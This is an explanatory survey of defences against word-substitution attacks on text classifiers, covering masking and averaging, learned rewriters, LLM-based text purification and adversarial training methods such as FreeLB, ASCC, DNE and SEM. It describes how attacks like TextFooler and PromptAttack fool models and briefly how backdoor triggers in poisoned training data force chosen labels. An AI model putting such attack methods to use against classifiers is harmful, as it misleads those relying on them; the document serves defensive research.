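The defender chooses the label with the highest average. The doctored film review from the earlier example reads, "The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality." The classifier gave it a 0.46 probability of being negative and so labeled it positive. Suppose the defender makes four copies. The fillings and probabilities below are invented.

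| Copy | Position of the mask | BERT's filling | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In place of "engineered" | "difficult" | 0.63 |
| 2 | In place of "fully" | "completely" | 0.55 |
| 3 | In place of "reality" | "life" | 0.44 |
| 4 | New gap after "engineered" | "social" | 0.50 |

The average is 2.12 ÷ 4 = 0.53, so the system correctly labels the review negative. Copy 3 hides a word the attacker didn't change and makes the result slightly worse, but copies 1 and 2 each happen to remove a harmful substitute.

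The method depends on averaging many partly repaired copies, because no single copy is likely to remove all the attacker's changes. If each copy hid 15 per cent of the words, the chance of one copy hiding all three altered words would be 0.15³, or about 1 in 300. But the chance that at least one of ten copies hides a particular altered word would be 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 per cent.

Li and colleagues measured how much each part of the method contributes, using 100 IMDB reviews and attacks with 12 substitutes per word. The attacks queried the defended system as they searched. The figures are accuracy percentages.

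| System | Unaltered texts | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no defence | 94 | 10 | 5 |
| One masked and refilled copy | 87 | 20 | 13 |
| Several copies, averaged | 94 | 72 | 60 |
| Several copies, filler and classifier trained together | 95 | 76 | 67 |
| The same, with adversarial training | 93 | 86 | 77 |

With only 100 reviews, differences of a few points could be chance, but the jump from one copy to several is far too large to be. One copy probably fails for two reasons. Random filling damages some texts, as the drop in clean accuracy from 94 to 87 per cent shows. The masks are also random, so an attacker who sends hundreds of queries gets hundreds of different fillings, and one bad filling may be enough to flip the label.

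Adding still more copies did not help. Li and colleagues suspect that averaging over more copies gives smoother probabilities, which let a score-based attacker detect small differences between substitutes. If they are right, some of the protection comes from noise in the attacker's measurements rather than from repairing the text.

The last two rows of the table involve an optional change to the classifier. BERT can fill gaps and also classify texts, so one network can do both jobs. Let x be a training text, y its label and x̃ a randomly masked copy of x. Joint training minimises the sum of three errors:

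loss = error in labelling x + error in labelling x̃ + error in restoring x from x̃

This gets the classifier used to texts with gaps. The adversarial version also shifts the embeddings of the masked text slightly, in the direction that increases the loss, and trains the network to label and restore the text despite the shift. Both options change the classifier, so they count as robustness enhancement. A defender who rents a classifier can't use either, so the relevant figures are the 72 and 60 per cent in the third row.

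One of the paper's examples also casts doubt on how much text the system repairs. An IMDB review begins with the writer claiming the common sense "to know that oil can not last forever". TextFooler fooled the undefended BERT by changing a handful of words, such as "have" to "possess". Against the full system it changed far more, producing "I know the wonderful general sense to knows that oils can not last endless". The system still correctly classified this as positive, with 80.1 per cent confidence, even though most of the attacker's words remained in the four refilled copies that Li and colleagues print. Only one copy turns "endless" back into "forever", and all four keep "general sense" or something equally odd.

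Li and colleagues argue that long candidate lists make the attacked text barely readable, which an attacker would normally want to avoid. Longer lists also weaken the defence. Under TextFooler on IMDB, the full system's accuracy was 81.5 per cent with 12 candidates (K = 12) and 51.0 per cent with 50.

### Learning to reverse an attack

Random masking treats every word alike, although attackers leave recognisable traces. Gupta and colleagues built ATINTER (Adversarial Text Interceptor and Rewriter), which learns from examples what those traces look like and how to reverse them. It uses T5, a language model that takes one text as input and generates another.

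To collect training examples, Gupta and colleagues ran TextFooler on every text in a classifier's training set. They kept the finished adversarial texts and also every intermediate version, paired each with the original, and trained T5 to produce the original. They also included unaltered texts paired with themselves, so that T5 would learn to leave ordinary text alone. TextFooler's three changes to the film review would give four training pairs:

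| Input to the rewriter | Required output |
|---|---|
| "contrived situations … totally estranged" | "contrived situations … totally estranged" |
| "engineered situations … totally estranged" | "contrived situations … totally estranged" |
| "engineered situations … fully estranged" | "contrived situations … totally estranged" |
| "engineered circumstances … fully estranged" | "contrived situations … totally estranged" |

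The intermediate versions haven't yet fooled the classifier, but each one lowers the probability of the correct label, so Gupta and colleagues treat each as harmful in itself. The rewriter also receives such versions in use, because an attacker who searches by querying the defended system submits one half-finished text after another. Reversing the early changes gives the search less to build on.

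Gupta and colleagues measure success by the share of initially correct predictions that remain correct under attack (100 minus the attack success rate). This share is a little higher than accuracy under attack because it excludes texts that the classifier mislabelled before the attack. On SST-2, for example, ATINTER raised the share under TextFooler from 4.8 to 24.0 per cent. Since clean accuracy was 92.0 per cent, the classifier still labelled about 22 per cent of all texts correctly (0.92 × 24.0).

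Gupta and colleagues tested whether one rewriter could serve several classifiers. They trained ATINTER on attacks against a BERT classifier for SST-2, then placed it unchanged in front of three other SST-2 classifiers. The survival rate rose from 5.0 to 25.1 per cent for RoBERTa, from 2.9 to 17.8 for DistilBERT and from 4.2 to 19.0 for ALBERT. Clean accuracy fell by less than one point for all three.

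Using the same rewriter for other datasets worked less evenly. The table gives survival rates under TextFooler, in per cent, for BERT classifiers.

| Classifier's dataset | No rewriter | Rewriter trained on SST-2 | Rewriter trained on the classifier's own dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 10.7 | 29.3 | 21.1 |
| AG News | 18.2 | 30.8 | 73.0 |
| MNLI | 1.1 | 2.8 | 16.1 |

On MR, the SST-2 rewriter did better than one trained on MR. Both datasets contain film reviews, but SST-2 has about 67,000 training texts to MR's 10,000. Gupta and colleagues were surprised that a rewriter trained only on film reviews also helped protect a news topic classifier on AG News. It probably helped because TextFooler draws its synonyms from the same embedding whatever the subject, so the same odd words appear in attacks on both kinds of text. But the gain was less than a quarter of that from a rewriter trained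 on AG News, and on MNLI there was almost no gain. A defender can therefore reuse a rewriter for the same kind of text, but will probably need to train a new one for a different task.

Survival rates depend heavily on the size of the rewriter. Gupta and colleagues trained four versions of T5 for SST-2 and tested each against five attacks. The table again shows survival rates, with BERT without a rewriter in the top row.

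| Parameters in the rewriter | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TextBugger | DeepWordBug | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriter | 4.8 | 13.4 | 33.9 | 31.3 | 18.6 | 20.4 |
| 60 million | 11.3 | 15.5 | 33.6 | 31.4 | 17.5 | 21.9 |
| 220 million | 24.0 | 23.1 | 34.2 | 40.5 | 25.3 | 29.4 |
| 770 million | 31.1 | 30.4 | 36.9 | 51.0 | 39.5 | 37.8 |
| 3 billion | 39.3 | 35.1 | 42.7 | 57.5 | 54.8 | 45.9 |

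The smallest rewriter is barely better than no rewriter. After that, each roughly fourfold increase in size adds about eight points to the average, with no sign of levelling off at 3 billion parameters. Clean accuracy stays at about 92 per cent throughout.

Larger rewriters do better against DeepWordBug, which misspells words, even though the training examples contained only synonyms. They must have learned to correct spelling from ordinary text before Gupta and colleagues trained them. Increasing the rewriter's size helps least against BAE. BAE takes its substitutes from BERT, so they look less like TextFooler's and are harder to recognise as out of place.

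Gupta and colleagues also tried training the rewriter without attack examples. They took 100,000 sentences from Wikipedia, replaced 15 per cent of the words in each with random neighbours from a word embedding, and trained the rewriter to restore the originals. On SST-2 this raised the survival rate under TextFooler only from 4.8 to 9.6 per cent. Adding the Wikipedia sentences to the usual training raised it from 24.0 to 26.5 per cent. Training on random substitutions therefore helps, but most of ATINTER's benefit comes from training on examples of a real attack.

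An attacker could also attack the rewriter directly. Gupta and colleagues did not test this, but they expect it to be difficult because the attacker never sees the rewriter's output probabilities and because small edits tend to cause large, unpredictable changes in what such a model writes. But an attacker may not need a method designed for the rewriter. When TextFooler queried the whole system, using only the final classifier's probabilities, it succeeded on about three-quarters of the SST-2 texts that the classifier had labelled correctly.

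### Prompts that contain the answer

If larger rewriters do better, a defender might ask a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, to clean up the text. These models have far more parameters than ATINTER's T5, and they need no training on attacks because they follow written instructions. Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Adversarial Text Purification*, using the version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 current in November 2023. They report that it raised accuracy under attack by over 65 points on average.

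However, the main prompt reveals the correct label. The model plays a teacher grading a quiz, in which the altered text is the question and the classifier's wrong label is the student's answer. The prompt includes the list of categories, the wrong label and the correct label, and instructs the model to write a new sentence with the same meaning that "will be classified correctly according to the correct label".

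A real defender has the altered text, the list of categories and the label the classifier assigned, but doesn't know whether that label is wrong. The correct label is what the defender is trying to find out. A prompt that identifies the assigned label as wrong also reveals too much, because a film review wrongly labelled positive must be negative.

Moraffah and colleagues compared three prompts on AG News, using a BERT classifier and TextFooler attacks with 50 candidate substitutes per word. The classifier was 95.1 per cent accurate on the unattacked texts.

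| Prompt | Content | Accuracy on attacked texts |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | Altered text, categories, wrong label and correct label, with an instruction to make the new text fit the correct label | 81.3% |
| P1 | P0 without the instruction to correct the misclassified label | 78.0% |
| P2 | Altered text and a request to paraphrase it, with neither label | 52.7% |

Moraffah and colleagues conclude from P1 that their method works almost as well when the correct label is unknown. This follows only if P1 leaves out the label itself. If P1 leaves out only the instruction about the label, the model can still use the label without being told to.

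P2 is the only prompt that a defender could certainly use. Its accuracy of 52.7 per cent is a large improvement on the 19.4 per cent that Li and colleagues measured for an undefended BERT classifier under the same kind of attack, but it is 28.6 points below the headline result for AG News. The correct label may account for much of this gap, which Moraffah and colleagues treat as proof that careful prompting is necessary. They also used P0 for their IMDB results, where accuracy under the same attack reached 73.5 per cent.

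Two years later, the method still included the label. *Systems and Methods for Adversarial Text Purification via Large Language Models* (Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), a patent application published in May, lists both a "misclassified label" and a "correct label" among the inputs to the prompt. Another claim covers plain paraphrasing, which a defender could actually carry out.

P0 would also cause problems on ordinary text, because it states as fact that an attacker has manipulated the sentence and that the classifier mislabeled it. Most incoming texts are unaltered and correctly labeled, so if a defender filled in the classifier's answer as the "wrong" label every time, the model would receive false information about nearly all of them. It might then rewrite an unaltered negative review to sound positive. To avoid this, the defender would need to reliably detect adversarial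 text before rewriting it. Moraffah and colleagues report the classifier's accuracy on clean text, but not its accuracy after GPT-3.5 has rewritten clean text.

### Rewriting without the label

Several other methods withhold the label. The prompt in LLAMOS (Lin and Zhao, 2024, *Large Language Model Sentinel*) describes the kind of text and the classification task, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. It states that some sentences may have been attacked, without identifying them, and instructs the model to leave ordinary sentences unchanged and correct the others so that they get the right label. It also gives six pieces of advice, including changing as few characters as possible, correcting clear spelling errors and removing redundant symbols.

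Lin and Zhao protect two large language models used as classifiers, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, against PromptAttack. In this attack, a language model writes the adversarial text. The attacker gives the model a sentence, explains the task and asks for a version with the same meaning that will get a different label. PromptAttack combines nine such instructions, covering changes to characters, words and whole sentences.

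With GPT-3.5 as the classifier, one version of PromptAttack overturned 56.0 per cent of correct predictions on SST-2. LLAMOS reduced this to 23.8 per cent. On RTE, a task similar to MNLI, it reduced the rate from 34.3 to 8.9 per cent. The largest reduction in any test was 37.9 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 45.6 for Llama 2.

LLAMOS sometimes missed changes that a person would spot at once, such as a string of added symbols. Lin and Zhao therefore added a second prompt, which tells the model that its new sentence still contains a particular kind of harmful content and asks it to try again. This improved the results considerably, but someone has to notice and describe the problem, so the defender again needs to know something about the attack.

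Lin and Zhao also tested LLAMOS against an attacking model over repeated rounds. In each round, the attacker could change at most two letters of a sentence that LLAMOS had cleaned, and LLAMOS then cleaned the result. Neither model beat the other completely. This is a harsher test than a single round, although an attacker limited to two letters has far less freedom than TextFooler.

A large language model can instead be trained for the task, as Gupta and colleagues did with T5. *Large Language Model Text Adversarial Defense Method Based on Disturbance Detection* (2025) presents such a system, LLMAD, which rewrites text with ChatGLM3-6B, an open model with about 6 billion parameters. To save computing power, LLMAD's developers froze the model's original weights and trained a small set of additional ones, a technique called low-rank adaptation.

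The training data combined adversarial texts from three attack programs with real human mistakes from two collections of corrected English, one of 1,244 exam scripts by learners of English and one of 1,397 student essays. The main tests used different attack programs (PWWS, TextFooler and DeepWordBug), so the results give some evidence of how the method handles unfamiliar attacks. The prompt specifies "minimal modifications" and a sentence of about the same length.

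LLMAD doesn't rewrite everything. A small recurrent network first estimates, for each word, the probability p that the word is wrong. It then blends the word's embedding with the embedding of a blank:

new embedding = p × blank + (1 − p) × word

A word with p = 0.9 becomes nearly a blank, while one with p = 0.1 barely changes. LLMAD combines the values of all words with a high p into a score for the text and sends the text to the rewriter only if the score passes a threshold. It uses the suspicious words only to decide whether to rewrite. The language model receives the whole text and chooses what to change.

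In an example from the paper, an attacker misspells four words of a negative film review, including "mvoie" for "movie" and "solppy" for "sloppy". LLMAD corrects all four, and the classifier's answer changes from positive back to negative. LLMAD also capitalises a "the" that the reviewer had left in lower case. This change is harmless, but it shows that even a rewriter told to change as little as possible may edit text that nobody attacked.

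LLMAD's average accuracy was 81.5 per cent on IMDB, 68.9 on questions from Yahoo! Answers and only 56.8 on AG News. On IMDB, removing the detector and rewriting every review lowered accuracy under attack by 2.5 to 2.9 points. Keeping the detector but having BERT rather than the language model choose replacement words lowered it by 5.3 to 7.2 points. The rewriter therefore contributes more than the detector, though rewriting only the suspicious texts is better than rewriting them all. On unaltered texts from AG News and Yahoo! Answers, the whole system lowered accuracy by at most 3.3 points.

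Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Reformulation is All You Need*, change the wording as much as possible. They ask GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for three new versions of each text: a paraphrase, a summary and a back-translation. The classifier labels each version, and the majority label is used. If all three labels differ, which can happen with the four categories of AG News, the summary's label is used, because summaries did best in their experiments. They reason that an attack relies on details that hardly matter to a human reader, such as a typing error or an unusual synonym, and that a thorough rewording should lose those details and keep the main point.

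The table shows their accuracy figures, in per cent.

| Defence | Unaltered texts | DeepWordBug | PWWS | TextBugger | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 15.5 | 12.3 | 27.4 | 4.7 |
| Rewording by GPT-4o | 92.1 | 89.5 | 82.0 | 88.8 | 79.1 |
| Rewording by GPT-2 | 88.8 | 85.9 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 74.0 |

The paper's table caption lists the model and dataset as RoBERTa and AG News, but its text lists them as BERT and SST-2. The text is probably right, since the scores without a defense resemble those that Gupta and colleagues found for BERT on SST-2.

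The last row shows the results for GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model small enough to run on the defender's own computer. Jiang and colleagues collected 10,000 sentences of various types from the internet, had GPT-4o reword them in all three ways, and trained three copies of GPT-2 to imitate the results. The sentences were unrelated to the classification task, and the training used no class labels. Even so, accuracy under TextFooler was within about five points of GPT-4o's. Rewording alone can evidently undo much of an attack, even without information about the correct label.

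That seems to conflict with the 52.7 per cent that Moraffah and colleagues got from plain paraphrasing. Jiang and colleagues used a newer model, several rewordings instead of one, and different prompts and attack settings, any of which could explain the difference.

These high scores are also partly due to how the defences were tested. Jiang and colleagues, like Moraffah and colleagues, attacked the undefended classifier and reworded the finished texts afterwards. TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips, so many of its texts have only just crossed the boundary between two labels, like the film review at 0.46. Almost any rewording might push such a text back. ATINTER's 24 per cent on SST-2 comes from a much harder test, in which the attack kept searching until it got past the rewriter.

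Unlike most word-by-word repairs, rewording can also disrupt attacks that use sentence structure or style. Jiang and colleagues tested it on backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with the training data so that a hidden signal in the text triggers a chosen label. When the signal was a poetic style, rewording by GPT-4o cut the attack's success rate on SST-2 from 78.7 to 23.5 per cent. A sentence structure was harder to remove, and rewording cut that attack's success rate from 87.4 to 43.7 per cent.

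### Repairing the text or choosing the label

The formal goal of restoration, f(T(x′)) = y, does not require T to repair the text. A rewriter could read a film review, decide that it is negative, and write "This film is terrible", which the classifier would label negative. The system would score highly on restoration, but its accuracy would be the rewriter's own accuracy at classifying reviews.

Prompt P0 encourages this behaviour because it provides the label and asks for a text that matches it. LLAMOS could also produce it, because its prompt describes the task and asks for a sentence that will get the correct label. Readers can't tell from accuracy figures whether this has happened.

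ATINTER cannot have relied only on writing favourable or unfavourable sentences when it moved from SST-2 to AG News, because that would not help a classifier tell sport from business. Jiang and colleagues' copies of GPT-2 also learned to reword sentences without learning any categories. Both rewriters must therefore have removed some of the attacker's changes, or at least weakened their effect.

The classifier can also label a rewritten text correctly even when the rewriter has changed its meaning. One AG News item in Moraffah and colleagues' paper reports that American consumer prices fell because a sharp rise in energy costs had reversed. TextFooler changed several words, including "reversed" to "quashed". GPT-3.5 produced a fluent version in which prices fell "due to a significant increase in energy costs", the opposite of the original explanation. The classifier labelled it business with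 99.9 per cent confidence, so it counted as a success in the test.

Rewriting can also restore the correct label without repairing every word the attack changed. In a news item about an e-mail scam, TextFooler had changed a police force's "fraud squad chief" to its "deception battalion massa". GPT-3.5 reworked the sentence around this phrase but left the phrase unchanged. The classifier still returned to the correct label, science, with 99.4 per cent confidence.

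Whether such errors matter depends on the task. A false statement about energy prices doesn't change an item's topic label, because the item is still about business. On MNLI, the same mistake could reverse the right answer. Sentiment classification falls in between, since a summary of a mixed review might keep the praise for the photography and drop the complaint about the plot. For any task, a defender should use the rewritten text only to obtain a label and keep the original for anyone who needs to read it.

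A large language model that understands the attacked text well enough to rewrite it may also be able to classify it. To test this, one can ask the model for the label directly and compare its accuracy with that of the rewriter and classifier together. Moraffah and colleagues don't report this comparison for GPT-3.5, so it is unclear whether their BERT classifier improved on GPT-3.5 alone.

Lin and Zhao's results partly answer this question, because their classifiers are already language models. When GPT-3.5 classified texts directly, PromptAttack overturned more than half of its correct answers on SST-2. Cleaning the text first more than halved that share. So a language model used as a classifier still needs a defence, at least for models of that generation, and a separate rewriting step can help.

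Keeping a separate classifier also has practical advantages. A company may have trained it on thousands of its own past decisions, such as which comments break its forum's rules, and a general model not trained on them may classify some comments differently. The classifier also gives a probability for every category, which the company may use to decide which cases to send to a person. In a system like LLMAD, the classifier can label most texts as they arrive, while the language model rewrites only those that the detector flags.

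## Robustness enhancement by changing how the classifier is trained

People still read the altered film review as negative, so the fault is arguably in the classifier rather than the text. The classifier gives too much weight to whether the critic wrote "contrived" or "engineered". A defender who can retrain the classifier can correct that fault directly instead of repairing every incoming text.

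A retrained classifier also needs no extra component when it is in use. It reads each text once, whereas the masking method in the previous section classifies ten refilled copies and the GPT-4o method needs three rewordings from a large model. A retrained classifier can still misjudge a text, but it works on the original wording, so it avoids rewriting mistakes such as turning "tony hawk" into "kevin pitch".

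In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) traced much of the classifier's vulnerability to its embedding, which turns words into numbers. They trained an embedding with a defence called ASCC, explained below, then froze it and trained an ordinary recurrent network on top with no other protection. Under a word-substitution attack on IMDB reviews, this network was 73.4 per cent accurate, compared with 7.9 per cent for the same network with a standard embedding. On unaltered reviews, it was less accurate than the standard version, at 84.1 per cent compared with 88.5.

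Training a robust classifier is difficult because the developer has to decide which changes to the text it should ignore without knowing which ones an attacker will make. The methods below differ mainly in how they describe those changes.

### Adding attacked texts to the training data

The simplest method is adversarial data augmentation. The developer trains a classifier, runs an attack such as TextFooler on its training texts, gives each altered text the label of its original, and retrains the classifier on both the original and altered texts.

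Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) found in *Searching for an Effective Defender* that augmentation raised a BERT classifier's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News from 19.1 to 38.6 per cent and hardly changed its clean accuracy. On IMDB under BERT-Attack, accuracy rose only from 5.8 to 7.4 per cent. They also note that the defender has to know which attack to expect.

Even when the training examples come from the right attack, they cover very little of what an attacker could write. Dong and colleagues calculate that an average IMDB review has 6¹⁰⁸ combinations of synonyms, or about 10⁸⁴. Training on random combinations doesn't work well because few of them flip the predicted label. Under attack, ASCC beat this kind of training by 46 percentage points on IMDB. The gap was only 7.8 points on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs similar to MNLI, where short texts allow far fewer combinations.

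Searching for the harmful combinations is slow. TextFooler averages 1,134 queries per IMDB review, so attacking all 25,000 training reviews once would take about 28 million queries. The retrained classifier will also have new weak points, so ideally the developer would repeat the search throughout training.

### Training against the worst small change

Adversarial training in embedding space makes that search take much less computation. Unlike words, the numbers in an embedding can change by any amount, so the developer can use gradients to find a damaging change in a few steps instead of trying synonyms one by one. The changed numbers don't have to match any real word.

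Let X be the embeddings of a training text, y its label, θ the classifier's weights and δ a change to the embeddings. The loss L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to y, so it is high when the classifier is wrong. The developer wants to solve

min over θ of the average over all training texts of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(X + δ), y) ]

Here ‖δ‖ is the overall length of the change and ε is the largest length allowed. The inner part searches for the most damaging change within that limit, and the outer part adjusts the weights so that this change does little damage.

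The standard way to approximate the inner maximum is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which takes several small steps in the direction that increases the loss. Each step requires a full pass forwards and backwards through the network, so training becomes several times slower. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, found a way to get more out of those passes. For each batch of training texts, FreeLB does the following:

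1. Start with a small random δ.
2. Classify X + δ and compute the loss. The backward pass gives two gradients, one for the weights and one for δ.
3. Add 1/K of the weights' gradient to a running total, where K is the number of steps, but leave the weights alone for now.
4. Move δ a distance α in the direction g that increases the loss fastest, so that δ becomes δ + α g/‖g‖. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it back to ε.
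5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been K passes, then update the weights once, using the total.

In an invented example with K = 3, the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 for the negative film review on the first pass, 0.80 on the second and 0.65 on the third, because δ becomes more harmful each time. The losses are 0.11, 0.22 and 0.43, and the update adjusts the weights to reduce their average, 0.25. FreeLB thus trains on every point along the way, as if the batch were K times larger. This takes almost no more computation than ordinary PGD, which makes similar passes but trains only on the final, most harmful point.

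Many language models are trained with dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units on each pass. If the selection changes between steps, each step attacks a slightly different network, so Zhu and colleagues keep the same selection for all K steps. On RTE, a small sentence-pair task, this raised accuracy from 87.1 to 88.1 per cent. Ordinary training reached 85.6 per cent.

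Those accuracies are on unaltered text, because Zhu and colleagues originally designed FreeLB to improve performance on ordinary inputs. The improvement was modest. On GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, FreeLB raised BERT's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4. This is an advantage over restoration, which usually lowers accuracy on unaltered text somewhat. It is also surprising, since adversarial training of image classifiers has lowered accuracy on ordinary images by as much as 10 to 15 per cent.

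Zhu and colleagues measured robustness only to tiny changes in the embeddings, not to attacks that replace words. They describe their embedding attack as strictly stronger than one on the text because it can make changes that no choice of words could produce. That is true only if ε is large enough to reach the attacker's substitutes. If the nearest synonym lies further away than ε, the classifier learns to resist changes smaller than any an attacker would make.

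### Searching further: FreeLB++

Li and colleagues trained BERT classifiers with different values of ε to test how much the limit matters. The figures are accuracy percentages for FreeLB.

| Limit on δ | Unaltered texts | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95.4 | 30.5 | 43.6 |
| 0.1 | 95.5 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |
| None | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |

The last two rows are identical because a limit of 1 was too loose to have any effect. Each step moves δ by α, so K steps can move it at most Kα from where it started. Without a limit, how far the search can go depends only on the number of steps.

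On this basis, FreeLB++ removes the limit and takes many more steps, 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB, whereas Zhu and colleagues used two or three. Accuracy under TextFooler was 51.5 per cent with FreeLB++ and 31.6 with FreeLB on AG News, and 45.3 and 29.4 on IMDB. FreeLB++'s clean accuracy on AG News was 95.1 per cent, slightly above the 94.5 of a classifier with no defence.

The improvement depends on the dataset. Under BERT-Attack, FreeLB++ raised accuracy on IMDB from 21.7 to 39.9 per cent, but on AG News it scored 41.8 against FreeLB's 43.9. Li and colleagues also compare their version with what they treat as the usual limit, 0.01, citing FreeLB. Zhu and colleagues used that value for only one task, and their limits for eight others ranged from 0.15 to 0.6. The gain from 30.5 to 45.8 in the table therefore comes partly from comparing against an unusually tight limit.

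Adding search steps helps only up to a point. Clean accuracy peaked at 5 steps and accuracy under attack at 30, and each fell beyond its peak. Li and colleagues suggest that a long search ends at points that no longer resemble the original text, and that training on too many of them harms the classifier. A developer has to find the best number of steps by experiment, and each extra step adds another pass through the network.

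### Staying among a word's synonyms

FreeLB searches in every direction from a word, but an attacker can only move to other words. Several methods therefore restrict training to the area around a word's synonyms. To see how, imagine an embedding with only two numbers per word and a synonym set of three words:

- "contrived" at (0, 0)
- "engineered" at (4, 0)
- "artificial" at (0, 4)

The convex hull of these words is the smallest region that contains all three and every straight line between its points. Here it is a triangle with an area of 8. The smallest upright rectangle around the words has an area of 16, and a circle centred on "contrived" that reaches the other two has an area of about 50. Dong and colleagues argue for the hull because the extra space in the other shapes trains the classifier to resist changes that no attacker can make, which makes it harder to learn useful distinctions.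 This extra space grows quickly with the number of dimensions, and real embeddings have hundreds.

Any point in the hull is a weighted average of the words:

v = w₁ × contrived + w₂ × engineered + w₃ × artificial

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for instance, give the point (1.2, 0.8).

**DNE** (Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble), introduced in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), draws the weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate weights that add up to 1. One setting controls whether the points tend to fall near a single word or near the middle of the hull. Starting from a random point, DNE takes several gradient steps to increase the loss and trains on all the points along the way, much as FreeLB does.

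DNE also widens the hull to include synonyms of synonyms, though with less than half the weight. When the system is in use, DNE samples points around each word it receives, classifies several such versions of the text and averages the results. If an attacker has replaced the critic's "contrived" with "engineered", the defender receives only "engineered" and samples around that. Some synonyms of "engineered" are not synonyms of "contrived", so training has to cover them too. Unlike most methods here, DNE adds work at run time, because it classifies several versions of each text.

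**ASCC** (Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination) searches the hull for the worst point. Dong and colleagues start with an unrestricted number ŵ for each synonym and convert these numbers into weights:

wⱼ = exp(ŵⱼ) ÷ [exp(ŵ₁) + exp(ŵ₂) + exp(ŵ₃)]

The results are always positive and add up to 1, so the search can adjust the numbers freely and never leave the hull. But the worst point might be a blend that corresponds to no word. ASCC therefore subtracts a penalty from the loss that the search is trying to maximise, in proportion to the entropy of the weights:

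H(w) = −(w₁ log w₁ + w₂ log w₂ + w₃ log w₃)

Entropy is high for an even blend and zero for a single word. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have an entropy of 1.03, while weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39. Penalising entropy therefore steers the search towards points close to real substitutes. Adding the penalty raised a convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB under the PWWS attack from 61.6 to 75.7 per cent.

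After each search, ASCC trains the classifier to label the original text correctly and to give the altered embeddings nearly the same probabilities as the original. Gradients reach the embeddings of all the synonyms in the blend, so training adjusts them together. This also happens in DNE, and Zhou and colleagues believe it is the main reason DNE works.

Dong and colleagues tested ASCC on IMDB against the Genetic attack, which keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly recombines the most damaging ones. ASCC raised a recurrent network's accuracy under attack from 1.0 to 79.0 per cent but lowered its clean accuracy from 88.5 to 82.5 per cent. With BERT, accuracy under attack rose from 16.4 to 70.2 per cent, but clean accuracy fell from 92.2 to 77.5 per cent. That is about 15 more mistakes in every 100 ordinary reviews, which few companies would accept unless attacks were very common.

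**SEM** (Synonym Encoding Method) removes the differences between synonyms. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, group words that lie close together in an embedding and give each group a single code. An encoder placed before the classifier replaces every word with its group's code, both in training and in use. SEM requires no extra training data and no change to the classifier's design. Goyal and colleagues count it as perturbation control because the encoder changes the input, but the method relies on training the classifier on the encoded text.

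Suppose the defender uses the synonym set above, and the attacker replaces "contrived" first with a listed word and then with "laboured", which is not listed.

| Method | In training | Attacker uses "engineered" | Attacker uses "laboured" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNE | Trains on random points in the triangle, then on more harmful ones | The word is a corner of the region that training covered | Outside the region, unless "laboured" is a synonym of a synonym |
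| ASCC | Finds the most harmful point, usually near a corner, and trains on it | The word is a corner of the region that training covered | Outside the region |
| SEM | Gives all three words one code | The classifier receives the same input as before, so its answer cannot change | The classifier receives a different code and has no protection |

In an embedding with hundreds of dimensions, an unlisted word almost never falls inside the triangle by chance. With DNE and ASCC, the protection probably fades gradually outside the triangle, since a network's output tends to change little between nearby points. If "laboured" lies just outside, the classifier may well treat it like the other three. SEM, by contrast, gives complete protection inside a group and none outside it.

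SEM's complete protection depends on grouping synonyms well, but they don't divide neatly. "Funny" is close to "laughable", which is close to "pathetic", but a classifier that can't tell "funny" from "pathetic" will misread many reviews. Dong and colleagues tried a crude version that merged all words linked by a chain of synonyms. Accuracy on IMDB was 71.3 per cent both with and without an attack. No substitution could change the classifier's answer, but the merging had removed so much information that the answer was often wrong. SEM groups words by distance, which limits such chains, and is much more accurate on clean text, as the results in the next part show.

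*Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020) argues that fixed codes are also too restrictive when an encoded test text lies far from anything in the training data. Its method swaps words for random synonyms during training, so the classifier is trained on many versions of each text instead of one.

### Limiting how far the output can move

A more recent method doesn't search for harmful changes at all. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, train the network so that no small change to its input can move its output very far. They do this with a Growth Bound Matrix (GBM), a table M with one row for each output number and one column for each input number. Each entry is an upper limit on how fast output i can change as input j changes:

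|∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ| ≤ Mᵢⱼ for every permitted input x

From this they derive a limit on the effect of any change δ:

|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Mᵢ₁|δ₁| + Mᵢ₂|δ₂| + … + Mᵢₙ|δₙ|

Suppose a network with two inputs gives "negative" a score of 1.0 and "positive" a score of 0.4. The row of M for "negative" is (0.5, 0.2), the row for "positive" is (0.3, 0.1), and a substitution changes the two inputs by 0.3 and 0.4. The negative score can fall by at most 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.23, to 0.77. The positive score can rise by at most 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.13, to 0.53, so the label stays negative.

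In training, Bouri and Saoud add up all the entries of M and include the total in the loss:

loss = (1 − β) × classification error + β × sum of all Mᵢⱼ

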